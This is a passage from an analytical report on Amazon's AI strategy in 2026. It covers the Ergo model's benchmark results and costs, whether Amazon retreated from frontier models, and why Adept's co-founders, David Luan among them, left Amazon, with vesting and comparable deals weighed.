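Ergo came first among open-weight models on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the other eight. Amazon argues that its private tests are more objective because it kept their data out of training, whereas a developer can tune a model to do well on a public test. That concern is reasonable, but the private tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and a team can design a model for that kind of work without training on the test questions.

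Amazon's argument also weakens its claim to be near the frontier. If the private tests are the better guide, Ergo is about 20 points behind Opus 5.5 at software engineering, and its narrow lead on DeepSWE means little.

There is little independent evidence of Ergo's performance yet. On AutomationBench-AA, which has a public leaderboard that Amazon does not run, Ergo scored close behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the Agent Arena Index, Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It led the next American open-weight model by only four points, 1,108 to 1,104. The overall rank better indicates Ergo's distance from the frontier, though one company can hold many places in such a list with different versions of its models.

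Amazon's case for Ergo depends more on speed and price. On AI SWE, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because Ergo also solved more of the tasks, the difference is larger when measured by results:

cost per solved task = average cost per task ÷ share of tasks solved

This comes to about $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Ergo costs 20% less. The figures come from Amazon's own test and may differ on other work.

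### Whether Amazon gave up on the frontier

In July, two publications described the cuts as a defeat. The Next Web wrote that Amazon had "quit a race it never led" and had "stopped trying to build the cleverest brain itself". Wilkins wrote that Amazon's models had "turned out to be a bust". Amazon said that large models remained one of the most important things it was working on and that it was "sharpening our focus". eWeek similarly described Amazon as becoming more selective about where it put its resources.

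Wilkins was mainly judging the models Amazon had already built, and good evidence supports a harsh verdict. DeSantis admitted that they had not reached the frontier, and Amazon stopped developing the most ambitious ones. But Wilkins overstated how much of the line Amazon had abandoned. He wrote that Amazon had put its text models on ice, although it kept Nova 2 Lite. He also credited Business Insider's report to Bloomberg, so his article does not independently confirm it.

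The Next Web's prediction about what Amazon would do next was wrong. Within about a week, the site's own *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon was betting on one "genuinely competitive" new model, though it still called the change a retreat. Amazon then released Ergo, which is very large and was probably expensive to train. Amazon would have had little reason to do that if it had stopped trying to build advanced models.

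Amazon's own description is more accurate, but it leaves out how the goal has changed. In June DeSantis was talking about one of the most capable models in the world, whereas in December Amazon was promoting one of the fastest and cheapest. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) treated Ergo and the new chip system as an attempt to offer businesses far cheaper AI. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Jason Anderson of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy said Amazon had concluded that "their play is on the cost side and on the efficiency side". Mike Gualtieri of Forrester, another research firm, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

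Competing on price makes sense for Amazon. Many businesses want a model they can adapt and run themselves, and some would rather not use a Chinese one. Ergo lets Amazon sell them an American alternative, and running it on Trainium would also bring customers to Amazon's chips. Herrera reported that Amazon post-trained Ergo on a mix of chips that included Trainium. This partly supports Jassy's decision to put models and chips under one executive, though Amazon also needed other chips.

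Amazon's total spending, often cited as evidence that it hasn't given up, doesn't show how much it is spending on its own models. Herrera put the forecast for capital expenditure in 2026 at $220 billion, up from eWeek's figure of about $200 billion in July. eWeek's figure was already more than 50% above Amazon's spending in 2025, so the newer one is more than 65% above it. Much of this money pays for data centers and chips, which can train Ergo one month and run Anthropic's Claude for paying customers the next. The forecast does show how strongly Amazon believes in demand for AI.

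Amazon has also invested heavily in companies that compete with those models. By December 2025 it had put $8 billion into Anthropic, about 24 times the reported license fee for Adept's technology, and by July 2026 The Next Web was describing the investment as "tens of billions". In December 2025, Fortune also cited reports that Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI.

Some of the money comes back to Amazon. OpenAI had agreed to spend $38 billion on AWS's computing services before those talks, and Anthropic had agreed to train models on Trainium. Amazon can therefore profit if either company succeeds, even if few customers choose Ergo. This makes it less urgent for Amazon to have the best model itself, but gives it the income to keep trying.

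Amazon has continued to do both. On December 2, the day after it released Ergo, it announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centers on AWS equipment, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). By December 2025, its Alexa+ assistant, which the AGI organization was created to rescue, had begun using Claude to answer some questions.

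The evidence so far is more consistent with Amazon narrowing its AI work than abandoning it. The company gave up several models and a research site to build one model that is competitive with other open-weight models and roughly a generation behind the best closed ones. DeSantis aims to catch up within a year, by about June 2027, and Ergo's scores are furthest behind on long tasks.

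## Why Luan and most of Adept's co-founders left Amazon

By the time Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, at most one of the five Adept co-founders it had hired was still at the company. The other four left over about 16 months. Luan is the only one whose reasons are public.

### Who left and when

Most of the record comes from the LinkedIn profiles that GeekWire reviewed in February 2026.

| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Next position |
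|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen | 4 months | Principal research scientist at Databricks |
| Augustus Odena | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| David Luan | 20 months | None announced |
| Kelsey Szot | At least 20 months | Still at Amazon in February 2026; unknown since |

Elsen left for Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, before Amazon founded the AGI Lab in December 2024, so he can't have been reacting to how the lab or Nova Act turned out. Odena and Nye left for Meta around the middle of 2025, between Nova Act's preview and its general release. Meta was then offering some AI researchers very large pay packages, so money may have played a part, but what it paid these two is not public.

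Coverage of the July site closure does not mention Szot, and no report of a new job has surfaced. CRN described the lab as working in both San Francisco and Boston, so closing the San Francisco site may not have ended every job in the group.

The co-founders seem to have left at a much higher rate than the people they brought with them. GeekWire reported in July that more than a dozen Adept hires had left. If the number was 13, including four co-founders, then nine of the other 35 to 45 people had left in two years, or 20% to 26%. That would be unremarkable at a technology company, but 13 is the minimum, so the true rate could be much higher.

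### How companies try to keep people after such deals

An employer cannot force anyone to stay, so it makes leaving expensive, mainly through vesting. The company promises a new employee shares but hands them over in stages, and an employee who quits loses any that have not yet vested. Companies also use retention pay, usually a cash bonus for people still employed on a certain date. Employees who leave early also have to repay some signing bonuses.

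In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer can also hold back part of what it owes the founders for their shares and pay it only if they stay for two or three years. Amazon did not buy the Adept founders' shares, and most of the license fee apparently went to investors, so Amazon probably had little to hold back and had to rely on the founders' pay as employees to keep them.

Amazon's usual share grant, as employees and pay guides have long described it, vests slowly at first:

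| Time since joining | Vests in that year | Total vested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 5% |
| 2 years | 15% | 20% |
| 3 years | 40% | 60% |
| 4 years | 40% | 100% |

Cash bonuses in the first two years typically make up for the small early amounts. The Adept team's terms are not public, and executives who arrive through a deal can often negotiate their own, so this schedule may not have applied to the team.

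Under that vesting schedule, Elsen would have left with no shares, and Odena and Nye with at most 5% of their grants. Luan would have kept 5% of his and forfeited the rest. If his grant was worth $20 million, an invented figure, he would have left with $1 million. Staying another four months would have brought him $3 million more, and staying until the middle of 2028 a further $16 million.

That may still not be enough to keep a founder with a good alternative from leaving. If Luan started a company that investors valued at $200 million and kept a quarter of it, his stake would be worth $50 million on paper. He would gain by giving up $19 million of Amazon shares if the stake was actually worth more than 38% of its paper value. Large companies can also match each other's offers by replacing the shares a recruit leaves behind.

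People sometimes stay in a job longer for the work than for the money. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the highest-paid employees in the industry, had put off leaving until Meta launched its new family of models. The report relied on one unnamed person. Luan similarly resigned less than three months after Nova Act went on general sale, but he has not said that he was waiting for the launch.

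### Luan's own explanation

Luan wrote that he could have taken on more areas at Amazon but preferred to spend all his time on research. He gave no other reason for leaving.

It fits the reason he gave in 2025 for the Adept deal. Amazon had introduced the lab as a place for "long-term research bets", but a year later its main product was a commercial service with outside customers. Luan wrote proudly about that service, so he doesn't seem to have resented the work, but he may not have wanted several more years of it.

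But founding a company is a poor way to get more time for research, because a founder has to raise money and recruit and manage people, as Luan knew from Adept. If he wanted only to do research, he could have looked for a research job at a large company, as Odena and Nye had apparently done. His explanation is more convincing if he meant that he wanted to do research without anyone above him deciding what the lab should work on.

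It is also unclear whether Luan asked Amazon for a job with fewer duties. A senior executive who turns down a promotion does not usually have to resign.

### The departure of Rohit Prasad

Prasad, Luan's first boss at Amazon, left at the end of 2025, eight weeks before Luan announced he was leaving. Executives often leave after the person who hired them does, because a new boss hasn't made them any promises and may have other plans for their team.

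The timing is the only evidence for this explanation. Luan's polite words about Prasad's successor, Peter DeSantis, are weak evidence either way. His reference to taking on more areas, if accurate, counts against the idea that DeSantis was pushing him aside. Elsen, Odena and Nye all left while Prasad was still in charge.

Another part of the same reorganization may have mattered more. In the memo Amazon published, Jassy gave Abbeel "the team that builds the base model", the large general model from which Amazon makes more specialized ones. This was probably the job in the division closest to the one Luan said he wanted, and it was no longer available after December 2025. There is no evidence that he had sought it or that Jassy had considered him for it.

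### Amazon's weak position in AI models

Bonifield (2026), in *Amazon’s AGI lab leader is leaving*, described Luan's exit as the loss of a top AI developer while Amazon "struggles to keep up in the AI race". Both Luan and DeSantis acknowledged that Amazon was behind. A weak base model would have been a problem for Luan, because Nova Act ran on one of Amazon's smaller models and an agent can only be as good as its underlying model.

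If this had been the co-founders' main reason for leaving, they would probably have gone to the companies with the best models, but none of them is known to have done so. Databricks does not compete at the frontier, and Meta was trying to catch up in 2025. Luan did not announce a move to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

He also gave up access to Amazon's computing power, which he had cited when defending the Adept deal. Very few other companies can pay for clusters as large as he had said his research would need. Either he had changed his mind about how much computing power he needed, or his new idea took less of it to test, or he found that working at Amazon did not give him enough control over its computers. His public statements don't establish which explanation is correct.

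### The money available to new labs

Investors were putting large sums into new AI labs in early 2026. On February 4, less than three weeks before Luan's announcement, Kahn (2026) reported that Adaption Labs had raised $50 million (*Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). The startup, founded by Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, who had both worked at the AI company Cohere, was developing AI that needs less computing power. Two weeks after Luan's announcement, Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris startup founded by the former Meta chief scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion.

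According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the company was less than three months old, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before counting the new money. They therefore got about 23% of it:

investors' share = $1.03 billion ÷ ($3.5 billion + $1.03 billion) ≈ 23%

LeCun raised two and a half times as much in one round as Adept had in total, and kept most of the company for its founders and staff. He is one of the most famous researchers in the field, so Luan could not count on similar terms. But Luan had run a well-known startup, and its investors had roughly got their money back. The $50 million that Hooker and Roy raised is a more realistic guide to what he could raise, and it was less than Adept's first round of $65 million.

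The money was already available in 2025, however. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) described several leading researchers who had grown dissatisfied with their jobs at large technology companies and started their own companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, had raised more than $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, had founded Thinking Machines Lab. Luan could have tried to do the same a year earlier, but he stayed at Amazon. Easy funding helps explain how he could afford to leave, but not why he left that month. It also doesn't explain why Elsen, Odena and Nye left, because all three took jobs at established companies.

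Luan may not have needed much of a reason to leave. He had spent three years at OpenAI and a little over a year at Google, so 20 months at Amazon was not unusually short for him.

### What happened to founders after similar deals

The table compares the Adept deal with six others. "Unconfirmed" means that the person joined the buyer, but no recent public report was found that establishes where they work now. Most of the prices come from press reports.

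| Startup and buyer | Date | Price | Founders in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI; Karén Simonyan unconfirmed |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | Luan, Elsen, Odena and Nye have left; Szot unconfirmed |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI; Daniel De Freitas unconfirmed |
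| Covariant, Amazon | August 2024 | $380 million | Abbeel leads frontier model research; Peter Chen and Rocky Duan unconfirmed |
| Scale AI, Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Alexandr Wang was leading a Meta AI lab in September |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen unconfirmed |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | About $20 billion | Jonathan Ross unconfirmed |

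Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, fits the pattern least well because Meta bought 49% of the company. In the other deals, the buyer mainly paid for a license and hired people. Windsurf made a tool for programmers, and Groq designs chips.

The last three deals are too recent to help much, which leaves four. Luan stayed at Amazon for 20 months, and none of those three deals had reached its twentieth month by early December 2026.

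Suleyman has stayed the longest. Microsoft's chief executive announced his arrival in a memo to staff on March 19, 2024 (Nadella (2024), *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*), and *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg (2026)) still described him as head of Microsoft AI on December 7, 2026. GeekWire reported that in March 2026 Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant to another executive so that Suleyman could concentrate on building frontier models. Without resigning, he got roughly what Luan said he wanted, which was fewer products to run and more time for new models, though outsiders could see the change as a demotion.

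Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and quit in 2021 to start Character.AI. The 2024 deal required him to return, according to Quartz (2026), but he left again in June 2026 after about 22 months. NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* put his reported earnings from the deal at $750 million to $1 billion. Someone with that much money has little need to wait for more shares to vest, so a large upfront payment can make a founder harder to keep. The Adept founders probably did not have this freedom, because the license fee did little more than repay their investors.

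Employees who did not arrive through a hire-and-license deal also leave. For example, the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic days after the news about Shazeer, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the founders in the table would probably have changed jobs in such a market even if they had been hired the usual way.

### Why Abbeel stayed at Amazon

Covariant is the most useful comparison because Amazon made both deals. It hired Abbeel and two other founders of the robotics startup about two months after it hired the Adept team. When Amazon opened the AGI Lab that December, it described Abbeel as an "Amazon Scholar", a title for academics who work for the company while keeping their university posts. A year later he was running research on frontier models, and he kept that job through the cuts of July 2026.

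Two of the explanations for Luan's exit also applied to Abbeel. Amazon's models were behind, and investors would surely have listened to a leading robotics researcher who wanted to start another company. Abbeel stayed anyway, so neither Amazon's weak position nor the supply of money was enough on its own to make a founder who had arrived in 2024 leave.

But when Prasad left, Amazon promoted Abbeel and gave him control of its most important model and the people and computing power to build it. Luan kept his lab and, by his own account, had a chance to take on more. This fits Luan's explanation that he cared most about the kind of work he did, but it fits equally well with the less flattering explanation that he left because Amazon had given the best research job to someone else.

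The two also differ in other ways. Abbeel still had his professorship at Berkeley, so he could have an academic career without leaving Amazon. Amazon also runs a huge number of warehouse robots, so Covariant's technology had an obvious use there from the first day, while the Adept team had to build a product and find customers for it. Any of these differences could matter more than the promotion.

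### What four deals can show

In two of the four older deals, the best-known founder left within two years. Four deals are too few for a useful estimate of how common such early departures are. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share who leave that early would run from about 7% to 93%.

Even the count of two depends on which founders one follows. Abbeel was Covariant's best-known founder, but Peter Chen was its chief executive, and Chen's current position is unconfirmed. Counting every founder separately doesn't help much either. The five from Adept had the same employer and license deal, and Odena and Nye left at about the same time for the same company, so their choices were probably not independent.

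The cases of Suleyman and Abbeel show that founders don't always leave soon after such a deal, and Shazeer's shows that paying a very high price doesn't guarantee that they will stay. But four cases are too few to show whether hire-and-license deals lose founders faster than ordinary acquisitions do.

Four of Adept's five co-founders left Amazon within 20 months, and no similar series of departures is known from the other deals. But reporters have followed Adept's founders more closely than most of the other founders, and several of the people marked "unconfirmed" may have left without any news coverage.

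### Luan since February 2026

In his farewell post, Luan wrote that he was excited to "swing at the next idea", which sounds more like starting a company than taking a job at another large one. By early December 2026, more than nine months later, no new company, employer or funding round of his had become public.

Luan may be working quietly for now, as other founders have done and as he may have done with Adept. A contract is probably not holding him back, since California, where the lab was based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

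Very large funding rounds in this industry usually leak, so the lack of reports so far is slight evidence that Luan did not leave with an investment like LeCun's already arranged. He could have raised a smaller sum privately, still be looking for money, or have dropped the idea.
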